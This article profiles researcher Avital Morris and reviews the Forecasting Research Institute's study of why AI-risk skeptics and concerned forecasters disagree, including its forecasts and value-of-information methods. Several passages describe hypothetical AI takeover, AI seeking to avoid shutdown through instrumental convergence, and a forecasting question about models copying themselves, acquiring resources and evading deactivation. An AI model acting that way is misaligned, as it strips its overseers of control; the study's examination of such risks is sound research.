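# The career and research of Avital Morris

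## Who Avital Morris is and what the public record shows

Avital Morris is a researcher who has published with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that looks for better ways to forecast high-stakes events. Morris's best-documented work is a study of why informed people disagree sharply about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues released it in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with Morris third among the seven authors. A journal version followed in December 2025. The team had 22 people with opposing views work on the question for eight weeks and found that neither side moved much toward the other.

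### Publications

The March 2024 report gives FRI as Morris's only affiliation. Its seven authors are not listed alphabetically: Josh Rosenberg and Ezra Karger come first, followed by Morris, Molly Hickman, Rose Hadshar, Zachary Jacobs and Philip Tetlock. Third is a fairly prominent place, but conventions on author order differ between fields, so it is not reliable evidence of a large contribution. The byline also does not show who designed the questions, dealt with the participants or wrote the text. The acknowledgements credit Page Hedley with data analysis and editing, and Taylor Smith and Bridget Williams with moderating. There is no good basis for attributing any particular finding to Morris rather than to the team.

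On 11 March 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, Rosenberg (as "Jhrosenberg"), Morris (as "AvitalM") and colleagues posted a summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. The same day, Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues published a post with the same title on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. When a reader, Ryan Greenblatt, pressed the team on how it had defined its outcomes, Rosenberg answered. The summary is poor evidence of what Morris personally thinks about AI risk, because it uses "we" throughout and she could have helped run a study of two camps without belonging to either.

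Morris's second FRI paper, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), came out five months later, on 12 August, as FRI's third working paper. Morris is fourth of its nine authors, again with FRI as sole affiliation. The paper tests a way of interviewing experts to find forecasting questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of AI risk. Forecasting Research Institute, Tegan and colleagues, including AvitalM, posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum the same day. The project ran from May 2022 to October 2023, overlapping with the disagreement study (April and May 2023). These dates do not establish when Morris arrived, since people often join a project partway through.

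The journal version of the disagreement study is *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis*. The Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page lists its authors as Rosenberg, Karger, Jacobs, Hickman, Morris, Harrison Durland, Otto Kuusela and Tetlock. Morris has moved from third to fifth, Jacobs has moved from sixth to third, and Hadshar is no longer listed. Durland, whom the team had thanked for editing in 2024, is now an author. The order may have changed because the article covers two studies and Jacobs and Hickman, unlike Morris, had also co-authored the journal paper on FRI's earlier tournament, but this is a guess.

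The LessWrong essay *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* also thanks Rosenberg, McCaslin, and "Avital Morris and others at FRI". The mention is minor but consistent with the second paper, since a conditional tree is a set of linked conditional forecasts, each an estimate of how likely one event is if another happens.

The FRI paper *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) lists thirteen authors, among them Rosenberg, Karger, Kuusela and Tetlock, but not Morris. The same four appear without Morris on a 2026 working paper on the Chicago Fed's *Todd Jones* page. FRI's projects have different teams, so a name's absence from one paper is weak evidence about who was on staff. Of sixteen posts that the Forecasting Research Institute made on the forum between July 2023 and November 2025,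 AvitalM shares the byline on two. The forum is even less help after August 2024, because every later post went up under the institute's name alone and Morris could have worked on any of them or none.

None of these papers, posts and profiles gives Morris's education, earlier jobs, title at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), start date or current position. In its founding announcement, FRI named a core team of six: Tetlock, Michael Page, Rosenberg, Karger, Tegan McCaslin and Jacobs. Morris is not on that list, but FRI said it also worked with contractors and outside collaborators, so Morris may already have been involved.

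### What FRI does and who pays for it

FRI dates from 2022. Its central difficulty is that the usual way of finding out who forecasts well doesn't work for the questions it cares about most. If someone gives an election result a 70% chance, researchers can score the forecast once the result is known, and a few hundred such scores separate skill from luck. Nobody can fully score a forecast about human extinction by 2100 within a working lifetime, or at all if extinction happens.

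The institute has tried several ways around this. One is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say and so gives them a reason to take care over a question that may never resolve. Its weakness is that a group can agree and still be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's description of itself, *About FRI*, also mentions expert panels on AI, bioweapons and nuclear risk, forecasts of what would happen under different policies, and adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The study that Morris co-authored used adversarial collaboration.

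Most of FRI's known funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. In *Forecasting Research Institute Science of Forecasting*, Open Philanthropy records two grants totalling $6,305,675 over three years, after an October 2021 grant for planning work by Tetlock. In *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*, it describes a further $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of AI experts to forecast AI's capabilities, adoption and economic effects. FRI introduced such a panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in November 2025.

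Open Philanthropy also funded both of Morris's 2024 papers. It makes grants to reduce risks from advanced AI, its staff suggested people for the worried side of the disagreement study, and Karger has been one of its advisers since 2023. What the team published shows little sign of leaning toward alarm. It presents the skeptics' very low numbers alongside the worried side's high ones and does not declare a winner. The connection matters more for who took part than for how the team reported what they said.

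### The co-authors

Tetlock, the senior figure, is FRI's chief scientist. He is a psychologist who received his doctorate from Yale in 1979 and taught for many years at Berkeley. Since 2011 he has been at the University of Pennsylvania, where he holds posts in psychology and at the Wharton business school. Open Philanthropy credits his research with showing that selecting excellent forecasters, training them and combining their answers makes forecasts more accurate.

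Tetlock has also studied adversarial collaboration itself. He, Calvin Isch and Cory Clark surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects, according to the abstract on the Wharton School page. Clear winners were uncommon. The scholars mostly reported that they understood the problem better but had to do more work up front. The sample contained only people who had finished a project, so it probably makes the method look better than it is. Even so, the results suggest that a collaboration on AI risk that ended with both sides roughly where they began is not unusual.

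Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago with a doctorate from the University of Chicago (2021). He cofounded FRI and is its research director. He is also a superforecaster, and he discussed this, the tournament and the disagreement study with Luisa Rodriguez in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Rosenberg, a member of FRI's core team from the start, is first author on both versions of the disagreement study. Jacobs was also on the founding team, Hickman worked on the tournament paper, Hadshar co-wrote several of FRI's 2023 posts on the tournament's AI forecasts, and Kuusela has continued to appear in FRI bylines into 2026.

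### Superforecasters

A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The word is also a trademark, and Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, decides who gets the official title. FRI uses the word slightly more loosely. Seven of the eight "superforecasters" in *Conditional Trees* have the official title, and McCaslin and colleagues say the eighth has a comparable record.

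Under the post by the Forecasting Research Institute and colleagues, Alex Lawsen, who took part in the disagreement study, questioned how far such a record carries over to AI and the year 2100. Lawsen wrote that superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions that resolve within months, and that several people on the worried side had records as good or better. David Mathers, a forecaster who had worked on the earlier tournament, largely accepted this but defended a narrower claim that doesn't rely on the superforecasters' own number. Mathers argued that careful people with no particular reason for bias had spent many hours on a long, informal argument and come away unconvinced, which is a bad sign for the argument.

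That seems right but incomplete. The AI experts also spent months hearing the superforecasters' reasons and were not convinced either. Counting only the experts' failure to persuade the superforecasters requires another reason to think the superforecasters are better judges. Mathers offered one, that people who work on AI safety have more to lose from changing their minds. This is plausible, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it.

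### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The disagreement first showed up clearly in the earlier tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI researchers ran from June to October 2022. They announced the results on 10 July 2023. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a multi-stage contest among 169 forecasters, some of them superforecasters and some experts on particular dangers. The organisers asked for probabilities of short-, medium- and long-run threats from AI, nuclear war, biological pathogens and other causes. They required participants to explain their numbers and rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as good forecasts. The idea was that months of argument should bring out anything one side knew and the other did not.

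The median superforecaster put the chance of AI-caused human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. This roughly eightfold gap persisted throughout the tournament, even though the two groups often agreed about AI in the near term.

Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs, Hickman and Tetlock returned to this in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025, in a paper whose abstract is also on the Wharton School page. Four months of shared arguments should have brought participants closer together if they were ideal Bayesian reasoners, who revise their probabilities correctly with each new piece of evidence. The researchers suggest that participants instead looked for confirmation of what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where they ran little risk of being embarrassed by the outcome. As evidence, they report that the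 strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts.

The second finding is more telling than the first. Someone who sincerely thinks the danger arrives only with much more capable systems would also make extreme long-run forecasts and ordinary short-run ones. That belief doesn't explain as well why someone would misjudge fellow participants' views, since their arguments were there to read. But someone can be wrong about how many others share a view and still be right about AI.

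The tournament covered AI as one topic among many and left the reasons for the gap mostly unexplained. In April 2023, FRI started a second project on AI alone, with fewer people, who each spent more time on it. Morris's name is on that study.

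## How the 2023 study of disagreement about AI risk worked and what it found

### Participants and procedure

The study ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people for a "skeptic" group and 11 for a "concerned" group. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts from the earlier tournament, where they had all put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The team picked people who had explained their forecasts well and seemed collaborative.

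For the concerned group, the team wanted people who would probably give a figure above 10% and could argue for it clearly. It started with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, such as people at the research organisations Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several of those who joined had strong public forecasting records. The team did not require members to start above 10%, and one started at 4%.

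Everyone forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The team defined this as either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" beginning before 2100, in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the human population stays below one million for at least a million continuous years. A disaster that killed nine people in ten would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

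Before the discussions, the team asked the skeptics to read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays that argues AI could transform the world this century, and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of the debate took place on an online forum, where participants posted forecasts with their reasons and answered each other. Moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when an exchange turned combative. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts for 2100. The team moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls. Most skeptics also attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government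 research agency.

The team asked participants to work three to ten hours a week for eight weeks, or 24 to 80 hours in total, and paid them by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median time worked was 80 hours among skeptics and 31 among concerned participants.

### How far the forecasts moved

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
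| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the two groups' median forecasts shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. It isn't clear which way the skeptics moved overall, since their median rose slightly and their mean fell. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another raised a forecast to correct a typo. At both the start and the end, the most worried skeptic's forecast was lower than that of the least worried member of the concerned group.

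Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but only one gave a reason that sounds much like the effect of an argument from the skeptics. That participant had a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. OpenAI's GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were beginning to respond. Three participants gave the policy response as their reason, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Of the other two, one had shifted some probability to an AI "takeover" that falls short of existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason.

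The effects of news and argument are somewhat hard to separate, though. Several skeptics had argued that people would react once AI looked threatening. One of the three participants who cited policy said the change came mainly from thinking harder about regulation, which that participant's original model had largely left out, and the project may have prompted that thinking. The study had no comparison group of worried experts who followed the news for two months without taking part, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall would have happened anyway, though most of it probably would have.

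Isch, Tetlock and Clark found in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) that scholars who work with their opponents rarely abandon their original theory. One scholar said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". The 22 people in the AI study had less reason to change their minds than those scholars, who had produced new data together, because they had arguments, forecasts and news reports to go on.

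### Whether the two sides understood each other

The team considered four explanations for the disagreement: different expectations about what would happen by 2030, poor engagement, different expectations about the longer term, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI. The first explanation depends on the cruxes and how the team measured them.

Many people blamed the deadlock in the earlier tournament on poor engagement. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before. Peter McCluskey, a participant, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The new study addressed both complaints by giving the skeptics much more time and better-prepared opponents.

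To check whether the two groups understood each other, the team asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side, then compared each group's arguments for its own view with those its opponents gave for that view. The lists match fairly well. Both groups listed the skeptics' arguments that extinction needs many things to go wrong, that killing literally everyone is hard, and that the case for alarm is mostly theoretical. Both also listed the concerned group's arguments that progress is fast, that commercial and political incentives discourage caution, and that nobody knows how to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

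Each group's summary of the other side omitted or barely mentioned a point that the team came to see as central to the dispute. The concerned group's leading argument was that *survival* would need many things to go right, but this does not appear among the themes in the skeptics' summary of their opponents. The skeptics argued that there was too little evidence that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people, which the concerned group mentioned only in passing. People can list most of an opposing case without appreciating the force of its most important part, but these omissions don't prove that anyone failed to understand, since each person could name only three arguments.

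Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that understanding an argument may take more than being able to summarise it. Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics, while one skeptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group. The team calls its evidence against poor engagement "moderate" in the body of the report and "strong" in the conclusion, and "moderate" seems right. The study makes it hard to believe that the skeptics had never heard the case for concern, which was the most common version of the complaint about poor engagement.

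### What each side expected in the longer term

At a participant's suggestion, the team also surveyed everyone about a wider range of outcomes. The groups agreed on more than their main forecasts would suggest, and both expected AI to keep advancing. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that "powerful AI" would exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The survey defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of US economists.

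The groups disagreed about what would happen next. The team asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics said it would never happen. Some participants did not think such a change would necessarily be bad.

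The team read the skeptics' written reasons and held three follow-up calls to find out why people who expect powerful AI this century also expect humans to stay in charge for another 350 years. Some skeptics expected a long tail of important tasks to keep needing humans, as has happened with self-driving cars. Others thought AI's physical skill would lag behind its cognitive skill, and that an AI would need physical skill to gain control of resources. Skeptics also thought society might build powerful AI but hold back from using it widely, because of the cost or by a coordinated decision. The median skeptic gave this last outcome a 20.4% chance by 2100, while the median concerned participant gave it 4%. These reasons explain a delay of decades more easily than one of centuries, and the team lists the gap among its open questions.

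The other large disagreement was about goals. Many in the concerned group relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. On this view, an AI could wipe out humanity without hating anyone, either as a side effect of using the Earth for something else or to remove a threat to its plans. The skeptics replied that few of the goals an AI might have require killing everybody. One skeptic, whom the team calls Blake, pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Others added that violence and deception have drawbacks, which is why predators choose their fights. A concerned participant called Teshi instead compared AI to humans, who shape most of the planet's surface to suit themselves and leave other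 mammals to live with the result.

Both comparisons support the claim that indifference can do great damage. They differ on whether it would wipe out humanity, and the study's definition depends on that. The survey shows the same split. The median probability of an AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 12% among the concerned group and 0.02% among the skeptics. The medians for extinction through human misuse of AI were much closer, at 0.5% and 0.03%. The skeptics were more pessimistic than the concerned group about misuse causing a large fall in human well-being, at 4% against 2%.

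The team then asked when, if ever, AI would cause at least one of three severe harms: extinction by any of these routes, a 50% fall in population, or average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Median chance of at least one severe harm from AI | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

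The two groups came closest to agreeing in the last row, where the concerned group put the chance of severe harm within a thousand years at 40% and the skeptics put it at 30%. (The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because medians of separate questions need not add up.) The team treats this as substantial evidence that the disagreement shrinks when the questions cover longer periods and a broader set of harms.

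The two groups' totals are similar, but the agreement is limited because they have different harms in mind and put them centuries apart. That difference would matter a lot to a policymaker deciding what to do this decade. If participants found 2100 hard to forecast, they must have found 3023 harder still, so the similar numbers may partly reflect similar uncertainty. The survey does show that the skeptics weren't complacent. Several said their own numbers were worryingly high, and one described even a 1% risk as high.

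### Different ways of reasoning

The team's remaining explanation is that the two groups reason differently about the future in general. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and theories about complex events are usually wrong. The concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents, when humans arrived. This group was also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone or that humans will go on living safely beside something much smarter than themselves.

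Teshi described the difference as one between "default-success" and "default-failure" reasoning. Suppose humanity faces four independent hurdles, each with a 30% chance of going badly. If extinction requires all four to go badly, its probability is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If survival requires all four to go well, the probability of extinction is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Two people could agree about every hurdle and still give estimates of extinction risk almost a hundredfold apart, because they disagree about whether humanity gets a second chance after a failure.

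This account of the dispute is plausible and explains why the two sides so often failed to address each other's arguments. But the evidence for it is weaker than for the forecasts. It comes from the team's reading of what participants wrote and said, and the team describes a detailed analysis of worldviews as beyond the scope of the project. The account also overlaps with the previous explanation, since someone who thinks the world changes slowly will naturally give later dates for AI.

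Another problem is that the team drew nearly all of the skeptics from superforecasters and most of the worried group from people who work on AI risk. Superforecasters built their reputations partly by relying on base rates, or how often similar things have happened, while AI safety researchers study something that has never happened. The groups' different styles of reasoning may therefore reflect their professions more than a general difference between skeptics and worriers. A good test would be to give the same people a long-range dispute unrelated to AI and see whether they divide the same way. The team suggests similar research.

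### Objections to the sample and the questions

The sample of 22 people was small, and with 11 in a group, the median is just the sixth-highest forecast. The team also chose participants because they disagreed, and anyone who thinks the risk is around 5% had little chance of being included, so the size of the gap can't be used to infer how opinion is spread among informed people.

Selection matters even more for the finding about persuasion. The skeptics had already been through the tournament's four months of argument, and by recruiting people who had forecast below 1% there, the team probably ended up with some of the skeptics least likely to change their minds. Most of the concerned group worked on the subject and must have known the standard objections. Another two months of argument did little to change the views of these 22 people, but they had already heard a lot of it, so the study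 doesn't show that argument about AI risk fails to change minds in general.

Recruiting through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community also meant that the 11 worried forecasts were not independent judgments, because people in that community read many of the same essays and talk to each other. Staff at the funder helped choose the skeptics' reading. Critics of the tournament had complained that the best advocates were absent, so it was sensible to ask people who knew the field to name good ones. That method is fine for testing whether the best available case persuades skeptics, but it is a poor way to find out how worried AI experts are, and quoting the 20% as a survey result would be misleading.

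The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the study, partly because the skeptics had extra reading and expert sessions and partly because they chose to spend longer on their forecasts. Lack of exposure to the other side's arguments is therefore a weak explanation for why their forecasts changed little. The concerned group spent less than half as long, and the team describes no matching list of skeptical reading for them. They may have considered the skeptics' arguments less thoroughly, although their forecasts changed more.

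Some readers objected to the definition of catastrophe. One, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general, and that the focus on extinction might be misleading. The same reader asked whether AI "displaces" humans if people defer to AI advisers who really serve their interests, or gradually turn themselves into something artificial. If participants interpreted "displaces" differently, that accounts for some of the 405-year gap between 2045 and 2450.

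The team also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, which partly addresses the main question's focus on extinction. The medians were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the skeptics. With this broader definition, the ratio between the groups falls from well over a hundred to about thirty, but the disagreement is still very large. The question doesn't cover a future in which most people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. One concerned participant shifted probability from extinction to takeover, which counted as a fall in risk on the main question.

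A more basic objection is that participants should not have been giving single probabilities at all. Lohn (2026) argues this in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and uses this study's starting medians as an example of the problem. Lohn distinguishes randomness from ignorance. Suppose a die has one side with a star, two blank sides and three sides you haven't seen. Going only by the sides you have seen, the probability of rolling a star is one in three. But you have positive evidence of a star on only one side in six, which Lohn calls Belief, and a star is possible on four sides in six, which Lohn calls Plausibility. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance.

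For AI, Lohn proposes three numbers that add up to one: certainty that there will be a catastrophe, certainty that there won't, and ignorance. A forecast of 25% might then mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, from someone who claims to know the odds. It could also mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, from someone who has hardly any evidence and finds that a quarter of it points to catastrophe. The skeptics' 0.1% might likewise mean 0.00001, 0.00999 and 0.99. Two people with those last two sets of numbers would both be at least 99% ignorant and regard catastrophe as at least 99% plausible, but their forecasts in the study would differ by a factor of 250.

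Some participants seem to have been in roughly this position. Stella called their own forecast a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate", and Gus, a skeptic, thought long-term forecasts of this kind were very unreliable. Most research on forecasting accuracy covers questions that resolve within two years. Asking the participants how much evidence they thought they had would have taken little effort, and the answers would have been useful.

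Still, ignorance can't account for the whole disagreement, because the skeptics gave positive reasons for expecting humanity to survive. Karger also had a practical reply, telling 80,000 Hours that decision-makers already rely on implicit forecasts when they discuss these risks, and that the aim was to make those forecasts explicit. A rough number that people can inspect and argue with is better than a hidden one, which is a good reason to ask for probabilities as well as Lohn's other numbers.

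### From the 2024 report to the 2025 article

The version that *Risk Analysis* published in December 2025 has a different list of authors and covers two studies, rather than the one in the 2024 report. A second study helps with the small number of participants, but it reduces selection bias only if the new participants came from outside the first study's two communities.

The title also changed, from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* to *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The newer title suits the evidence better because the forecasts from before and after the project are direct evidence of whether people updated their beliefs, while the explanation of why they disagreed depends much more on the team's interpretation.

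## How the team measured which questions would change people's minds

Rosenberg and colleagues had participants look for questions whose answers could change their forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. They were testing whether the two groups disagreed about 2100 mainly because they expected different things to happen by 2030, in which case events over the next few years would resolve much of the disagreement. They found no single question that was likely to do so.

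A good crux has to be uncertain as well as important. If AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much worse than the first, the median skeptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the skeptics thought this very unlikely, so they didn't expect the answer to change their forecasts much. The team calls events like this "red flags" and reserves "crux" for questions that still matter after allowing for how likely each answer is.

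Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks the team turned roughly 11 of the best into forecasting questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. There were 33 of these quick questions in total, plus four on which people spent about an hour.

### Value of information

For each question, participants gave the chance that the answer would be yes and their forecast of catastrophe if it was. The team then worked out what their forecast would be if the answer was no. It could do this because a consistent forecaster's current forecast has to equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is. If U is the catastrophe and C is a yes to the crux:

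P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

In one of the team's examples, a concerned participant has an initial forecast of 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance of happening. The forecast would fall to 6.2% if the crux happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The weighted average of these two forecasts is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%, which equals the initial forecast, as it should.

The rises and falls always cancel out in this way, so averaging them can't show how useful a question is. Value of information (VOI) instead measures the size of the change, whichever way it goes. It uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

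VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C) ‖ P(U))

where KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The result is how much the person expects their score on the main question to improve, where the score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The team chose a logarithmic measure because it thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

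In the example, using base-10 logarithms, the KL divergence is about 0.0536 if the crux happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't. The VOI is therefore 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127. The best possible question would be to ask an infallible oracle whether the catastrophe will happen. McCaslin and colleagues explain that the VOI of that question is the entropy of the original forecast, which here is −0.25 log 0.25 − 0.75 log 0.75, or about 0.244. The crux's VOI is about 5.2% of this maximum.

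Even though the crux scores only 5% on the team's measure, the participant would expect to move by 7.5 percentage points on average (18.8 points with a 20% chance and 4.7 points with an 80% chance). The oracle would move them by 37.5 points on average, so by this simpler measure the crux is worth a fifth of the oracle.

The matching skeptic starts at 1% and also gives a crux a 20% chance of happening. The skeptic would move to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't. The VOI is only about 0.0023, less than a fifth of the concerned participant's, but the oracle would also be worth much less to someone already 99% sure of the answer. The skeptic's crux is worth about 9.5% of the maximum.

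When the team took each participant's most informative question, the median share of the maximum was 5.29% in the concerned group and 9.53% among skeptics. These medians are probably somewhat too high, because each participant's top figure is the highest of more than 30 rough guesses, and some guesses will be high by luck. The questions that ranked highest for each group as a whole had median shares of 2.43% for the concerned group and 1.15% for skeptics.

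Many answers had zero value of information (VOI). The study's public files, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, include a skeptic called Eve who put the risk at 3%. Eve gave a 15% chance of a yes to a question about AI-assisted cyberattacks but would have stayed at 3% if the answer was yes, so the question's VOI for Eve is zero.

The Forecasting Research Institute's code for these measures, *voivod*, has one function for people who give only P(U), P(C) and P(U|C) and another for people who also give P(U|not C). Asking for the fourth number would have let the team check more of the answers for consistency. With only three, a careless answer also distorts the fourth number, which the team calculates from the others.

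### Which questions mattered to whom

| Yes by 2030 | Concerned: forecast if yes | Concerned: share of maximum VOI | Skeptics: forecast if yes | Skeptics: share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 6% | 2.43% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for a year | 40% | 2.04% | 0.20% | 0.00% |
| Experts agree on a solution in principle to alignment | 2% | 1.51% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
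| Evaluators find that AI can replicate and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1.35% | 1.00% | 0.90% |
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 28% | 0.43% | 1.00% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters expect technology that could cause extinction by 2100 | 25% | 0.00% | 0.75% | 0.45% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 0.00% | 0.10% | 0.00% |

All the figures are group medians. Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The team doubts this is simple deference. If people whose judgment you trust become much more worried by 2030, something has probably happened that would worry you too. This reasoning doesn't apply to people whose judgment you don't trust, and seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said the answer wouldn't change their view at all.

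Otherwise, the concerned group cared most about alignment, while the skeptics cared most about lethal technology and real examples of AI seeking power. This fits what each side had argued. Someone who thinks it would be very hard to kill everyone, for example, should want to know whether anyone has found a way to do it.

Rosenberg and colleagues' claim that the two groups' top questions don't overlap depends partly on how they ranked the questions. The question about replication and shutdown ranks eighth for the skeptics by raw VOI but second by share of the maximum, and it is in the concerned group's top five either way. The team also repeatedly resampled its 11 skeptics to see how much of the ranking was due to chance, and found that most of the order below the top few questions was noise.

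The question about US economic growth was one of six with no value to the median person in either group. More than half of each group saw no clear link between US growth and AI risk. Many also thought 4% growth wasn't surprising enough to mean much, since the US had grown about that fast in the late 1990s. Even growth that clearly came from AI could be bad news, because it might show that AI was becoming more powerful, or good news, because it might show that people could control AI well enough to put it to work.

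The team also asked about a much larger economic change, global growth above 15% in a single year by 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median skeptic 2%. The question was worth 8.93% of the maximum to the concerned group, more than any question about 2030. But participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 said it would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said neither. The low ranking of the 4% question therefore reflects its threshold more than the relevance of economics.

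The wording of another question also caused problems. Both groups thought instrumental convergence was important, but the median person in each group got no value from a question about whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate it. One participant thought it would be easy to demonstrate, and another said the answer depended entirely on who was judging.

### The best shared crux

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them any closer together. The team therefore used a further measure, value of discrimination (VOD), which is the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce a disagreement. It defines the disagreement D between persons a and b as KL(a ‖ b) + KL(b ‖ a), using their forecasts of the catastrophe. Then:

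VOD = D now − [p × D if yes + (1 − p) × D if no]

Here p is a compromise between the two people's estimates of how likely a yes is. The team gets it by converting both estimates to odds, multiplying them and taking the square root. If VOD is positive, the two people should end up closer together, and if it is negative, they should end up further apart. Dividing VOD by D gives the share of the disagreement that the question should remove.

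The best question on this measure was about METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research, then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests whether advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. A version of this question was the best crux about 2030 for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The runner-up, on whether an AI would write and release better AI software without permission, was best for seven pairs.

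For the middle pair in the ranking, Blake (a skeptic) and Yael (concerned), the numbers were:

| | Now | Chance of yes | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The gap between them is 22.7 percentage points. It would grow to about 30 points if the answer is yes and shrink to about 19 if it is no. Their compromise estimate of a yes is 22%, so the gap is more likely to shrink. The team expects a reduction of 5.35%, from 22.7 points to 21.48. The 21.48 seems to come from applying the 5.35%, a logarithmic figure, directly to the gap in points. A weighted average of the two possible gaps is about 21.7, so the expected reduction is small either way, at one point rather than 1.2.

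Most of the expected agreement between Blake and Yael comes from the possibility that evaluators find nothing alarming and Yael becomes a little less worried. If evaluators did find something alarming, the skeptics as a group would react more strongly than Blake, and their median forecast would rise tenfold to 1%. But they gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

The concerned group thought a yes much more likely, with a median estimate of 25%. If the skeptics have underestimated that chance, this question is more likely to change their minds than they expect. When the team recalculated the skeptics' VOI using the concerned group's estimates of how likely a yes was, the median for this question rose more than a hundredfold. Some concerned participants thought a yes would show that dangerous AI was arriving sooner, while others would be reassured that the evaluators had caught it.

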